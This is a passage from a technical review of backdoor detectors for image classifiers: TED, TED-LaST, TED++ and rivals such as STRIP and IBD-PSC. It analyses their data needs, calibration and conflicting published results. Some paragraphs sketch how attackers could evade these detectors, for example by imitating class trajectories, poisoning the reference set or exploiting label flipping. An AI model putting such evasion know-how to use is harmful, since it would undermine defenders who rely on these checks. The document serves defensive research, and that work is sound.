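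TED-LaST's total gain over TED against Adap-Blend was 0.112. Nearly all of it must come from something other than the weights, most likely the class-specific detectors. The weights' small contribution is also what one would expect if standardisation cancelled most of the weighting. Someone who wants a simpler detector could probably keep TED's ranks, fit one detector per class, and leave out the graphs and modularity.

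### What the method demands, and what nobody has tried

TED-LaST needs more clean data than TED because it fits a detector to each class instead of one to all of them. Mo and colleagues write that using 200 photos per class follows their earlier work, but the appendix of the TED paper lists 20 per class for CIFAR-10. The difference matters more for TED-LaST. With 20 photos per class, TED could fit its detector to 200 trajectories, but TED-LaST would have about 20 for each detector. Each trajectory has about 20 ranks, so a detector would have about as many trajectories as ranks, and a 5% threshold would depend on a single photo.

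Some classes may also have too little data. The algorithm groups clean photos by predicted class, so a class that the network rarely predicts gets fewer photos than the defender collected for it. Some classes also naturally vary more than others, so their separate detectors have to accept a wider range of trajectories. An attacker might do better by targeting one of these more varied classes. The published figures don't show results for each class, so the size of this weakness is unknown.

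All the attacks in these tests are adaptive in that they were designed to defeat detectors that look for unusual activations, but none was designed to defeat TED-LaST itself. An attacker who trained the network could estimate the layer weights from its activations and try to confine the remaining differences to layers with little weight, or train the network so that malicious photos follow the trajectories of the target class in particular. The original paper tested loss terms aimed at TED's ranks. The TED-LaST tests include nothing comparable, even though the method's class-specific detectors give an attacker a more precise pattern to imitate.

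The attackers here could also change only the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that attackers who control the whole training process had already made malicious and clean activations indistinguishable in the layer they targeted. TED was designed for users who download a finished network from a stranger, and that stranger may have controlled the whole training process.

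## How much clean data does the approach need, and how does TED++ reduce it?

TED-LaST catches more attacks than TED, but its tests used 200 clean photos per class. Le and colleagues presented TED++ at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining in November 2025 and tested it with as few as two per class.

### Two jobs for the same photos

TED ranks each new input against clean photos, which serve as its neighbours, and uses the clean photos' own trajectories to define what the outlier detector treats as normal. Both steps are harder with a small reference set.

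With fewer neighbours, the ranks become coarser. On CIFAR-10, the highest possible rank falls from 181 with 20 photos per class to 19 with two, and the average rank at a layer that carries no information about class falls from about 9.6 to 7. A triggered truck surrounded by other trucks then looks much less unusual.

Having few clean photos also makes calibration worse. With two photos per class, TED has only 20 trajectories to learn from, as few as each of TED-LaST's class-specific detectors would have with 20 photos per class. Xian, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* that many detectors don't guarantee how often they will flag clean inputs. A new clean photo has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n clean photos in a set that the detector has not learned from. A defender therefore needs at least 19 such photos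 to guarantee a false positive rate of 5%, and 999 to guarantee 0.1%.

Small sets also distort the estimate of normal behaviour. A reference photo can't be its own neighbour, so it has one fewer classmate in the set than a new photo does. With two photos per class, the reference photo would have an average rank of 10 at an uninformative layer, and the new photo 7. With 20 per class, the averages are 10 and 9.6. A very small set therefore makes clean trajectories look more erratic than they are, which makes malicious ones easier to miss. With one photo per class, a reference photo would have no classmate.

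### An activation far from everything

Le and colleagues argue that TED can also miss some backdoored inputs, because ranks ignore how far away the reference photos are. If the trigger moves a truck's activation to a region where no clean photo's activation lies, some reference photo is still the nearest. If that photo shows a dog, the truck gets a rank of 1.

TED++ describes the problem in geometric terms. An activation may consist of thousands of numbers, but clean photos of dogs differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and breed. Their activations should therefore lie close to a curved surface, called a submanifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a sheet of paper has two dimensions in a three-dimensional room. A tubular neighbourhood, or tube, is the set of all points within a fixed distance of the submanifold. The activations of clean dog photos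 should stay inside the dogs' tube at every layer, while those of a malicious photo may leave it at some layer.

Pythagoras' theorem explains why ranks can fail to reveal this. Suppose an activation lies on the flat sheet, 3 units from the nearest dog and 4 from the nearest truck. If the trigger moves it 12 units straight up from the sheet, the distances become √(3² + 12²), or about 12.4, and √(4² + 12²), or about 12.6, so the dog is still nearest. Moving at right angles to the sheet adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the order of the reference photos never changes.

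The activations of 50 reference photos can differ along at most 49 independent directions. In a layer with 4,096 numbers, an activation can therefore move in at least 4,047 other independent directions without changing any rank.

Le and colleagues also attribute the blind spot to distance concentration, the tendency of distances between random points to become nearly equal in spaces with many dimensions. If the coordinates follow independent normal distributions, the standard deviation of the distances is about half their average in two dimensions but only about 1% in 4,096 dimensions, so the nearest photo is barely nearer than the farthest. The blind spot exists even if this effect is weak. Le and colleagues don't measure how strong it is in their networks, and it should be weaker if clean activations really do lie near a surface with few dimensions.

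To illustrate this diagnosis, the TED++ paper plots activations from four layers of a network with a Trojan backdoor, whose trigger is designed to strongly excite chosen neurons. The activations of malicious and clean photos started close together and then separated. At the third of the four layers, most malicious photos were outside the estimated tube but still had the best rank. By the fourth, they had rejoined the clean photos. The plots use a method called UMAP to reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so they don't prove the diagnosis.

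### Adding a distance check

TED++ keeps TED's ranks but overrides them when an activation is too far from the predicted class.

1. At each layer, estimate the radius of the tube, τ, from distances between clean activations.
2. Find the reference photo of the predicted class that is nearest to the new input.
3. If it is farther away than τ, give the input the rank |V|, the number of photos in the whole reference set. Otherwise, keep the ordinary rank.
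4. Combine the ranks from all layers into a trajectory and score it with PCA.

For example, suppose a network has three classes, with four reference photos of each, so |V| is 12. The radius at one layer is 2.0, and the network labels three new photos "dog".

| New photo | Distance to nearest dog | Reference photos closer than that dog | Rank in TED | Rank in TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean dog | 1.3 | none | 1 | 1 |
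| Unusual clean dog | 1.7 | one cat | 2 | 2 |
| Triggered truck | 5.0 | none | 1 | 12 |

TED can't distinguish the truck from the typical dog at this layer, and it treats the unusual dog as the outlier. TED++ keeps both dogs' ranks the same and gives the truck a rank of 12. That is higher than any ordinary rank, because the first dog in a sorted list of these 12 photos always appears in ninth place or earlier.

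The check uses absolute distances, which TED was designed to avoid. But each layer has its own radius, so TED++ never compares distances from different layers.

For the last step, Le and colleagues give the reconstruction error as ‖R − R̂‖², where R̂ is the trajectory R rebuilt from PCA's main directions. Suppose there are only two layers, and clean ranks rise and fall together, so the main direction gives both layers equal weight. The trajectory (2, 2) is rebuilt exactly, with an error of 0. The trajectory (1, 2) is rebuilt as (1.5, 1.5), with an error of 0.5. The trajectory (1, 12) is rebuilt as (6.5, 6.5), with an error of 60.5, and TED++ flags it.

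In the same example, the trajectory (12, 12) also has a reconstruction error of 0, although the input is outside the tube at both layers. Reconstruction error only detects trajectories that break the usual pattern between layers. This limitation may rarely matter, since malicious photos in the Trojan example began inside the tube.

### Which radius?

Le and colleagues describe the radius in three different ways. All three use the number m of reference photos per class and a setting β, which is 0.5 in their experiments.

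- **The equation** takes the ⌈mβ⌉ photos of each class that are nearest to the new input (the brackets mean rounding up). It finds the greatest distance between any two of them within each class, then uses the largest result across all classes. The radius therefore changes with every input.
- **The pseudocode** computes one radius per layer from the reference photos, before any input arrives.
- **The text about choosing β** starts from the reference photo nearest to the input. The radius is the greatest distance from that photo to its own ⌈mβ⌉ nearest neighbours.

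The choice can change the result. In the example, ⌈mβ⌉ is 2. If the two nearest dogs are 1.6 apart, the two nearest trucks 2.0 and the two nearest cats 1.8, the equation gives a radius of 2.0. But if the dog nearest to the unusual clean dog has its two nearest neighbours at distances of 1.2 and 1.5, the third description gives a radius of 1.5. The unusual dog is 1.7 away, outside this radius, so it would get a rank of 12.

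The equation doesn't work with two photos per class. It selects one photo from each class, and the distance from that photo to itself is zero, so the tube has no width. Every new input would fall outside the tube and get the worst rank at every layer, making it impossible to tell inputs apart. Le and colleagues report good results with two photos per class, so their program must compute something else. The third description would work because it uses the distance between two different photos.

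The pseudocode also mistakenly ranks the nearest photo of the predicted class among photos of that class only, where it always comes first. If the pseudocode were followed literally, TED++ would check only whether an input is inside the tube. In the paper's text, TED++ ranks that photo among all the reference photos, as TED does. The documentation for Le and colleagues' public code does not explain the radius, so anyone repeating the experiments should follow the code rather than the equations.

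Le and colleagues varied β for only one attack, Blend, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole photo. Values from 0.5 to 0.9 worked best on CIFAR-10. Lower values made the tube too narrow and oversensitive, and higher values let a single odd reference photo stretch it.

### Results with 20, 10, 5 and 2 photos per class

Le and colleagues tested both detectors on a ResNet-18 network against nine attacks, including Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch, TaCT, SSDT and WaNet, which slightly warps the photo. The table gives the average AUROC.

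| Photos per class | CIFAR-10, total photos | TED | TED++ | GTSRB, total photos | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 860 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 430 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 215 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 86 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED++ has the higher average in every row. On CIFAR-10, it already leads by 0.12 with 20 photos per class, the number Mo and colleagues used for TED, and by 0.14 with five. Most of this lead therefore has little to do with scarce data, which suggests that the distance check detects something TED misses even with its usual amount of data. TED's average drops sharply only when the number of photos falls from five to two, which widens the lead to 0.25.

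The introduction to the TED++ paper overstates how much data TED needs. It states that TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean photos, but with 50 photos TED averaged 0.830 across the nine attacks. TED fell below 0.7 on three of them: Adap-Blend, Trojan and TaCT.

The total number of photos is also a poor guide to whether TED has enough data. On TinyImageNet, five photos from each of 200 classes make a reference set of 1,000, but TED's average AUROC over four attacks was only 0.693, compared with 0.892 for TED++.

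TED's performance varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With two photos per class on GTSRB, its AUROC was 0.9996 for the input-aware dynamic attack but 0.14 for Blend. A score of 0.14 means that TED rated the clean photo as more suspicious than the malicious one in 86% of pairs. The blind spot could explain this, since malicious photos that drift away from all the others can have better ranks than ordinary clean ones.

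TED beat TED++ in 14 of the 72 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with five photos per class, TED scored 0.992 against Blend and 0.965 against WaNet, while TED++ scored 0.921 and 0.917. On GTSRB, TED did better against SSDT at all four sample sizes. It scored 0.9996 to TED++'s 0.948 with 10 photos per class, and 0.939 to 0.804 with two. Le and colleagues don't explain these losses. They may occur because the distance check replaces a precise rank with the worst one. If some clean signs also fall outside the tube, they become harder to distinguish from malicious signs that TED would have ranked correctly.

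Small differences in AUROC may be due to chance. The public code uses 50 test samples by default, and the published AUROCs are consistent with tests on 50 malicious and 50 clean photos. With that few photos, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. TED also didn't always score higher with more clean data. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.965 with five clean photos per class and 0.756 with 10.

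### Better ranks, more false alarms

These AUROCs measure how well the ranks separate the two groups of photos, but not whether the calibration is right. The published F1 scores help check the calibration. If a test has 50 malicious and 50 clean photos, F1 equals 2 × TP / (TP + FP + 50), where TP is the number of malicious photos caught and FP is the number of clean photos flagged. For six of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with five reference photos per class, only one pair of whole numbers for TP and FP matches each detector's score.

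| Attack | Malicious photos caught by TED | Caught by TED++ | Clean photos flagged by TED | Flagged by TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 46 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Blend | 50 | 41 | 3 | 8 |
| Adap-Patch | 34 | 50 | 0 | 3 |
| Adap-Blend | 1 | 49 | 3 | 11 |
| TaCT | 1 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| SSDT | 39 | 50 | 3 | 9 |

With only 50 clean photos to work from, TED caught one of the 50 malicious photos in each of the Adap-Blend and TaCT tests, while TED++ caught nearly all of them. But TED++ also flagged 40 of the 300 clean test photos, about 13%, while TED flagged 12, or 4%.

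The TaCT result shows that the problem is the threshold. TED++ had an AUROC of exactly 1, so every malicious photo scored higher than every clean one, and a better threshold would have caught all 50 without a false alarm. The threshold is probably off because the same few photos determine the tube, the PCA directions and the threshold. Those photos fit a tube they helped define, but a new clean photo can fall just outside it at one layer, which makes its rank jump from 1 to 50.

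TED++ therefore reduces the number of clean photos needed as neighbours more than the number needed for calibration. A defender with 50 photos for the reference set would benefit from collecting a few hundred more to set the threshold. These extra photos would not need labels, because TED++ compares each photo with the class the network predicts for it.

### When whole classes are missing

Some classes may have no clean photos, and TED can't rank an input if the reference set contains nothing from its predicted class. Le and colleagues address this with a method called Nearest-Neighbour Label Flipping, which, despite its name, uses the network's confidence rather than neighbours. If the network predicts a class with fewer than two reference photos, TED++ switches to the class with the next highest confidence that has at least two, and computes the ranks for that class.

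TED++ justifies this by observing that clean photos of different classes stay fairly close together inside the network, while malicious photos move away from all of them. If so, the distance check should still work with a substitute class.

The table gives the average AUROC of TED++ as the number of removed classes increases. Each remaining class has five photos on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and two on TinyImageNet.

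| Share of classes missing | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.810 |
| 20% | 0.942 | 0.865 | 0.886 |
| 40% | 0.880 | 0.869 | 0.875 |

TED++ loses some accuracy on the first two datasets, but no individual score falls below 0.76. Its average improves on TinyImageNet. Le and colleagues suggest that fewer classes make the ranks less noisy.

When few clean photos are available, two from every class seem to work better than five from only some classes. On CIFAR-10, 20 photos from all ten classes gave an average of 0.946, while 30 photos from six classes gave 0.880. On GTSRB, 86 photos from all the classes gave 0.878, and 129 from about 60% of them gave 0.869.

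Label flipping may also help an attacker. If the reference set has no dogs and the network labels a triggered truck "dog", its second-highest-scoring label may well be "truck". TED++ would then compare the truck with other trucks, which it resembles in the early layers, so only the later layers and the distance check could expose it. Le and colleagues don't say which classes they removed, so it is unclear how often the attacker's target class was among them.

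Mo and colleagues had already trained TED on images from ten ImageNet classes and tested it on ten different ones. It caught 93.5% of malicious images and flagged 3.5% of harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.982. They don't explain where TED found neighbours for the new classes, which it must have had to compute ranks. The test therefore probably shows that normal trajectories from ten classes can serve as a standard for ten others. That worked against SSDT, but in the TED-LaST experiments, mixing classes made detection worse against attacks with laundry samples.

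### Can a detector do without clean data?

TED++ still needs two labelled photos per class. Some detectors need no clean data, but they require something else that a user of TED may not have.

A large batch of suspect data can replace the trusted clean set. Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2018 method that groups the activations of all the training samples in a class and treats small, dense groups as possible poison. It needs no trusted clean set because the many clean samples in the batch provide a baseline. A single photo sent to a deployed classifier doesn't come with a batch to compare it against.

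*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents the most thorough recent example, Telltale, which is designed for companies that collect training data from many contributors. Telltale also follows trajectories, but over the course of training rather than across layers. It trains a network on the suspect data and, after each pass through the data, records every sample's loss, a measure of how wrong the network is about that sample. It then works in four steps.

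1. Discard the part of each loss curve from before the training settles down.
2. Compress the rest with a small neural network to reduce noise.
3. Convert the result into the frequencies that make it up, with a Fourier transform.
4. Cluster the samples with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being told how many to expect.

In Gao and colleagues' pilot tests, poisoned photos had lower losses than clean ones when the backdoor worked on every class, but often higher losses when it was source-specific, so a simple rule about the losses would not be enough to tell them apart. The frequencies produced by a Fourier transform of the losses separated the two groups much better. Without the transform, Telltale's detection rate fell to 83.3% and its false positive rate rose to 40.1%.

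The choice of clustering algorithm matters because most datasets contain no poison. Algorithms that always form two groups, such as k-means, split even clean data. On a clean dataset, k-means wrongly flagged about half of the samples.

On CIFAR-10, Telltale found 99.9% of photos with a simple patch trigger and 97.35% of those in a source-specific attack. The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all tests, but some results in the paper fall slightly outside those limits. The detection rate was 94.65% on a set of spoken digits, and 1.24% of photos were flagged in a clean copy of CIFAR-10. A company that wrongly discards 1% of its training photos loses very little.

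Telltale requires the training data and the resources to train a network on it, so it can't replace TED. For users who have only the model and a small clean dataset, Gao and colleagues themselves recommend detectors that check live inputs.

A newer method, presented in *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), checks live inputs without any clean data. It is designed for vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 patches, blanks them out one after another in random order, and records the encoder's output after each step. A clean image's output changes gradually. With a backdoored image, the trigger dominates the output until the blanks destroy the trigger, and then the output jumps. BackdoorIDS clusters the outputs and flags the image if they form more than one group.

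The neighbours thus come from the image itself, but the method still needs calibration. A scaling factor determines how large a jump has to be to be flagged, and Huang and colleagues note that a low value causes more false alarms while a high one misses more attacks. Clean images also behave differently in large pretrained encoders than in smaller ones, so the factor is hard to choose well without having seen how clean images behave.

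BackdoorIDS also needs nearly 200 passes through the encoder for each image, while TED needs one. More importantly, like STRIP, it assumes that the trigger overwhelms the rest of the image. A source-specific backdoor also depends on the rest of the truck, so blanking out parts of the truck could weaken the backdoor gradually, without the sudden jump that BackdoorIDS looks for.

Comparing an input with its neighbours may be easier to give up than calibrating on clean data. A detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) follows an input through a model's layers without any reference photos to rank it against. It measures how similar the model's internal state at each layer is to the state at the next. But it still learns the normal pattern from a small clean dataset and sets its threshold with separate clean data.

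### If the reference set contains poison

The TED papers all assume that the reference photos are clean. Mo and colleagues tested wrong labels in the training data but not in the reference set. The TED++ paper warns only that an outlier among the reference photos can make the detector fail when β is high.

The definition of a rank suggests that even one poisoned photo in the reference set could weaken detection. Suppose the set has 20 photos per class, and one of the "dogs" is actually a truck with the trigger. At an early layer, where every truck is closer to a new triggered truck than any real dog is, the new truck should have a rank of at least 21. But the mislabelled truck is equally likely to be the nearest of the 21 trucks, the farthest, or anywhere in between, so the average rank falls to 11. With five photos per class, it falls from at least 6 to 3.5. In later layers, where the trigger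 dominates, the mislabelled truck may well be the nearest photo of all, which gives the new truck a rank of 1. The mislabelled truck would also be close enough to satisfy the distance check in TED++.

The danger is greatest when a defender takes reference photos from the poisoned training data. If an attacker adds the trigger to 500 CIFAR-10 photos from other classes and labels them "dog", those photos make up about 9% of the 5,500 with that label. A random sample of five of these 5,500 photos includes at least one poisoned photo 38% of the time, and a sample of 20 includes at least one 85% of the time.

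Collecting new photos avoids this risk, but a different camera might shift every new activation a similar distance away from those of the reference photos. This shift would often not affect TED, because the order of the neighbours would stay the same. TED++ might flag clean photos, though, because its distance check doesn't separate the effect of a new camera from that of a trigger. All the tests of TED and TED++ took their reference photos from the same datasets as their test photos.

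## Do the published results agree, and how does TED's family compare with other detectors?

Three papers test TED on images: the original, *TED-LaST* and *TED++*. Their results match closely on some attacks and conflict on others, most clearly on TaCT, the source-specific attack with a static trigger.

### Two results for the same attack

In Mo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, TED caught 95% of TaCT's malicious photos at an FPR of 0.75%, and 99% at an FPR of 2%. Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.743 for TED with 20 reference photos per class, the number the original paper lists for this dataset.

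AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, and TPR never falls as FPR rises. The 2023 figures therefore imply an AUROC of at least (0.02 − 0.0075) × 0.95 + (1 − 0.02) × 0.99, or about 0.98. The gap is smaller on GTSRB, where AUROC is at least 0.99 in the first paper and 0.933 in the later one.

The CIFAR-10 gap is too large to come from an unlucky choice of test photos. If Le and colleagues used 50 malicious and 50 clean photos, as their figures suggest, an AUROC of 0.743 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the gap is nearly five times that. A shortage of reference photos is also an unlikely cause, because in the same series of tests TED scored higher against TaCT with two photos per class (0.890) than with 20.

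The two studies used different networks. Mo and colleagues used the models from the original TaCT experiments, and their plots show ranks at six layers. Le and colleagues used ResNet-18, which they describe in a timing test as having 35 layers, a count that would fit 17 convolutional layers, 17 ReLU layers and one linear layer. But depth and extra layers did not hurt TED's results when Mo and colleagues tested the composite attack, which is also source-specific.

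The attacks may have differed too. Le and colleagues don't give the share of poisoned photos, the number of laundry samples, or the source and target classes. The choice of classes could matter a lot. In CIFAR-10, for example, a truck that the network labels "car" should have lower ranks in the early layers than one it labels "dog", because trucks look more like cars.

The last possible explanation is the code, because Le and colleagues wrote their own version of TED, and its reconstruction error may miss trajectories that PyOD's score would flag. But their version has no general fault. With 20 photos per class, it scored 0.9996 against SSDT on both datasets, in line with the original paper. Against the input-aware dynamic attack, it scored 0.899 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on GTSRB, while the 2023 results imply at least 0.91 and 0.98.

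The papers alone don't show which of these explanations is right. Both teams have published their code, so somebody could run both versions of TED on the same backdoored networks. If the results still differed, the code would be the cause. If they matched, the cause would be the networks or the attack.

### STRIP's results conflict as well

Mo and colleagues (TED-LaST) and Le and colleagues (TED++) both tested TED and STRIP against the plain square trigger, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. TED had 200 reference photos per class in the TED-LaST tests but only five in the TED++ tests, so some difference between its two columns is to be expected.

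| Dataset | Attack | STRIP, TED-LaST paper | STRIP, TED++ paper | TED, TED-LaST paper | TED, TED++ paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 97.3 | 23.2 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 8.2 | 81.9 | 69.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 1.9 | 68.5 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| GTSRB | Square | 87.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 | 94.2 |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 11.8 | 88.3 | 95.4 | 63.0 |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 6.8 | 94.7 | 60.1 | 91.5 |

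On GTSRB, TED nearly fails against Adap-Patch and handles Adap-Blend well in one paper, but does the reverse in the other. A smaller reference set might explain the lower Adap-Blend score in the second paper, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 60.1 to 91.5 for Adap-Patch.

STRIP's results are even harder to reconcile. It misses almost all the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch photos in the TED-LaST tests but catches most of them in the TED++ tests. On CIFAR-10, it also does far worse against the plain square in the TED++ tests, although Gao and colleagues designed it for that kind of trigger.

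STRIP doesn't use the network's internal layers, so differences in how the two teams programmed TED can't explain the difference in STRIP's results. The backdoored networks probably differed, and the settings for STRIP may have differed too. In the TED++ tests, both Adap attacks worked on more than 99% of triggered GTSRB photos. A trigger that reliable may still dominate the prediction after blending, which would make it easy for STRIP to detect. Mo and colleagues don't give the success rates of these two attacks, so we can't check whether their triggers were weaker.

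Attacks with the same name can therefore differ in how hard they are to detect. Comparisons between detectors are much more informative when the detectors are tested on the same backdoored network.

### SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC

These papers include three newer detectors for comparison. Like STRIP, each alters the photo or the network and measures the effect on the prediction.

SCALE-UP multiplies the brightness of every pixel and checks whether the label stays the same. A triggered photo tends to keep its label because the network reacts strongly to the trigger. But pixel values can't go above 255, so brightening may turn a patterned trigger plain white and destroy it.

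TeCo damages the photo in several ways, such as blurring it or adding noise, and gradually increases the severity. A clean photo tends to keep its label about equally well under each kind of damage. A triggered photo may keep its label under heavy blur but lose it with a little noise, and TeCo checks for this inconsistency.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) changes the network instead of the photo. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a convenient range. IBD-PSC amplifies the output of several of these layers and measures how confidently the altered network predicts the original label. If this confidence is above a fixed threshold, it flags the photo. Activations have no upper limit, unlike pixel values, which stop at 255, so IBD-PSC avoids SCALE-UP's problem.

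In one comparison in *IBD-PSC*, the paper's own detector had an AUROC of at least 0.97 throughout, while SCALE-UP's fell as low as 0.64. TeCo also did fairly well in that paper's experiments. Its lowest F1 score in one comparison was 0.67, higher than the 0.646 that was its best in any of the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB tests in *TED-LaST*. In those tests, TeCo scored 0.291 on CIFAR-10 even against the plain square trigger.

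### Which detector did best?

Le and colleagues ran STRIP, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC, TED and TED++ on the same networks. TED and TED++ had five reference photos per class. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.967 for TED++, 0.888 for IBD-PSC and 0.830 for TED. On GTSRB, TED++ averaged 0.958, and TED scored higher than IBD-PSC, with 0.907 against 0.837.

The results differ sharply between source-specific attacks and the rest, which those averages don't show. The next table averages the two source-specific attacks, TaCT and SSDT, separately from the other seven.

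| Detector | Seven other attacks, CIFAR-10 | TaCT and SSDT, CIFAR-10 | Seven other attacks, GTSRB | TaCT and SSDT, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.752 | 0.476 | 0.857 | 0.468 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.831 | 0.549 | 0.632 | 0.504 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.953 | 0.660 | 0.931 | 0.509 |
| TED | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.902 | 0.922 |
| TED++ | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

IBD-PSC and TED++ perform almost equally against the seven other attacks on CIFAR-10, with IBD-PSC scoring higher on five of them. Nearly all of TED++'s advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from the source-specific attacks, whose triggers lack the dominance that STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC rely on for detection.

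Le and colleagues' claim that IBD-PSC cannot detect source-specific attacks is slightly too strong. IBD-PSC failed against SSDT on both datasets and against TaCT on GTSRB, but its AUROC for TaCT on CIFAR-10 was 0.834, with an F1 score of 0.876. TED scored 0.686 in that test.

On TinyImageNet, IBD-PSC beat TED++ on three of the four attacks.

| Attack | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.810 | 0.882 |
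| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.585 | 0.960 |
| Trojan | 1.000 | 0.626 | 0.934 |
| SSDT | 0.335 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.693 | 0.892 |

TED++ has the higher average because IBD-PSC did worse than guessing on SSDT, which counts for a quarter of it. If SSDT counted for less than about 11%, and the other three attacks shared the rest equally, IBD-PSC would have the higher average.

TED++ is the safer choice against source-specific backdoors, which an attacker has good reason to use if they know that many detectors look for dominant triggers. IBD-PSC looks better against ordinary backdoors in a network with many classes. A defender could also run both and flag any input that either one flags, but this would raise more false alarms than using one alone.

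### Errors in the TED++ summary figures

The abstract of the TED++ paper reports AUROC gains of "up to 14%" over the next-best method. This is a relative gain on GTSRB, where TED++'s AUROC of 0.9575 is 14.4% higher than IBD-PSC's 0.8373, an absolute difference of only 0.12. But the next-best method on GTSRB was TED, which TED++ beat by 5.6%. The largest gain over the runner-up was on CIFAR-10, where TED++ beat IBD-PSC by 8.8%. The paper's conclusion gives this figure as 8.12%, which doesn't match its results.

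Some of the average F1 scores are also wrong. Le and colleagues report nine individual scores and an average for each detector, and the averages for TED and TED++ are too high.

| Dataset | Detector | Average F1, as printed | Average of the nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TED | 0.694 | 0.593 |
| CIFAR-10 | TED++ | 0.958 | 0.921 |
| GTSRB | TED | 0.816 | 0.788 |
| GTSRB | TED++ | 0.941 | 0.914 |

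The printed averages for STRIP and IBD-PSC are correct, and those for SCALE-UP are correct to within 0.001. TED++ still ranks first after the correction, but TED drops from third to fourth on CIFAR-10, behind SCALE-UP at 0.627.

Le and colleagues also write that TED++ had an AUROC above 0.95 in almost all cases. This is true with 20 reference photos per class (17 of 18 tests), but with five per class, the setting they emphasise, TED++ passed 0.95 in only 11 of 22 tests.

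### TED-LaST against TED++

TED-LaST appeared four months before TED++, but the TED++ paper by Le and colleagues neither cites it nor compares the two methods. The tests of TED-LaST used 200 clean photos per class, while those of TED++ used between two and 20.

The published scores of TED's successors, TED-LaST and TED++, can't show which is better, because the networks, the reference sets and probably the details of the attack differed between the two papers. Against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had an AUROC of 0.981 and TED++, with 20 photos per class, had 0.998. But TED itself scored 0.869 in the TED-LaST paper and 0.760 in the TED++ paper, so the two tests were not equally hard for it.

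A defender could combine TED-LaST and TED++, since TED-LaST changes which clean trajectories an input must resemble and TED++ changes how distance affects the ranks. With 200 photos per class, the defender could add the distance check from TED++ to the class-specific detectors of TED-LaST, but five photos per class would be too few to train those detectors.

### Access and running time

The detectors also make different demands on the user.

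| Detector | Access it needs | Passes through the network per photo |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | One for each blend |
| SCALE-UP | Predictions | One for each brightness level |
| TeCo | Predicted labels | One for each kind and severity of damage |
| IBD-PSC | Permission to change the network's parameters | One for each altered version of the network |
| TED, TED-LaST, TED++ | Activations at many layers | One |

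SCALE-UP and TeCo would suit a customer who can reach a model only through a web interface, although they would be expensive if the provider charged per prediction. Like TED, IBD-PSC needs the model's files, and its published version also needs a network with batch normalisation layers.

Methods in TED's family differ greatly in how many distances they compute for each new photo. TED++ compares the new photo with 50 others at 35 layers, which takes 1,750 distances. TED-LaST compares it with 2,000 others at about 20 layers, which takes roughly 40,000.

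Le and colleagues timed the detectors on CIFAR-10 and found TED++ about as fast as earlier methods, which they credit to its smaller reference set. TED could save the same time by using fewer reference photos, but it would lose more accuracy than TED++ does. Le and colleagues also warn that calculating ranks could take a lot of computation in very deep networks. Their timing test, which used small photos, is the only direct evidence of the family's speed.

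### Has anyone else tested TED?

Wei Luo and Leo Yu Zhang co-authored the papers on TED, TED-LaST, TED++ and IBD-PSC. The later papers are not neutral tests of TED, because a new detector looks better when the old one does badly. That doesn't make their results wrong, and the low scores they report for TED show that the group was willing to publish TED's weaknesses.

Abad and colleagues list both TED and IBD-PSC in their review but ran neither. No independent rerun of TED on these image datasets seems to have been published.

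They did run SCALE-UP, using the default settings in its code. On CIFAR-100, when 5% of the training photos were poisoned, the backdoors still worked on an average of 78% of triggered photos with SCALE-UP in place. On ImageNet-1K the figure was 87%, and accuracy on clean photos fell to 19%. SCALE-UP's default settings evidently did not carry over to the larger dataset, and it is unknown whether TED's would.

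Abad and colleagues blame part of this on tuning. Researchers often choose settings by experiment and don't explain how a user should choose them for a new dataset. They recommend tuning competing defences as carefully as the new one, or using default settings for all of them. They also recommend reporting a measure of spread, which none of the three TED papers gives for its detection scores. Without one, it is harder to tell whether the conflicts over TaCT and Adap-Patch reflect real differences or two unusual networks.

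Only about 5% of the papers in the review report running times, so Le and colleagues did better than most by including a timing test. Running times matter because defences can be slow. In the reviewers' own experiments, several defences failed to finish within 10 hours, and the successful runs alone together took more than 170 days of computing time.

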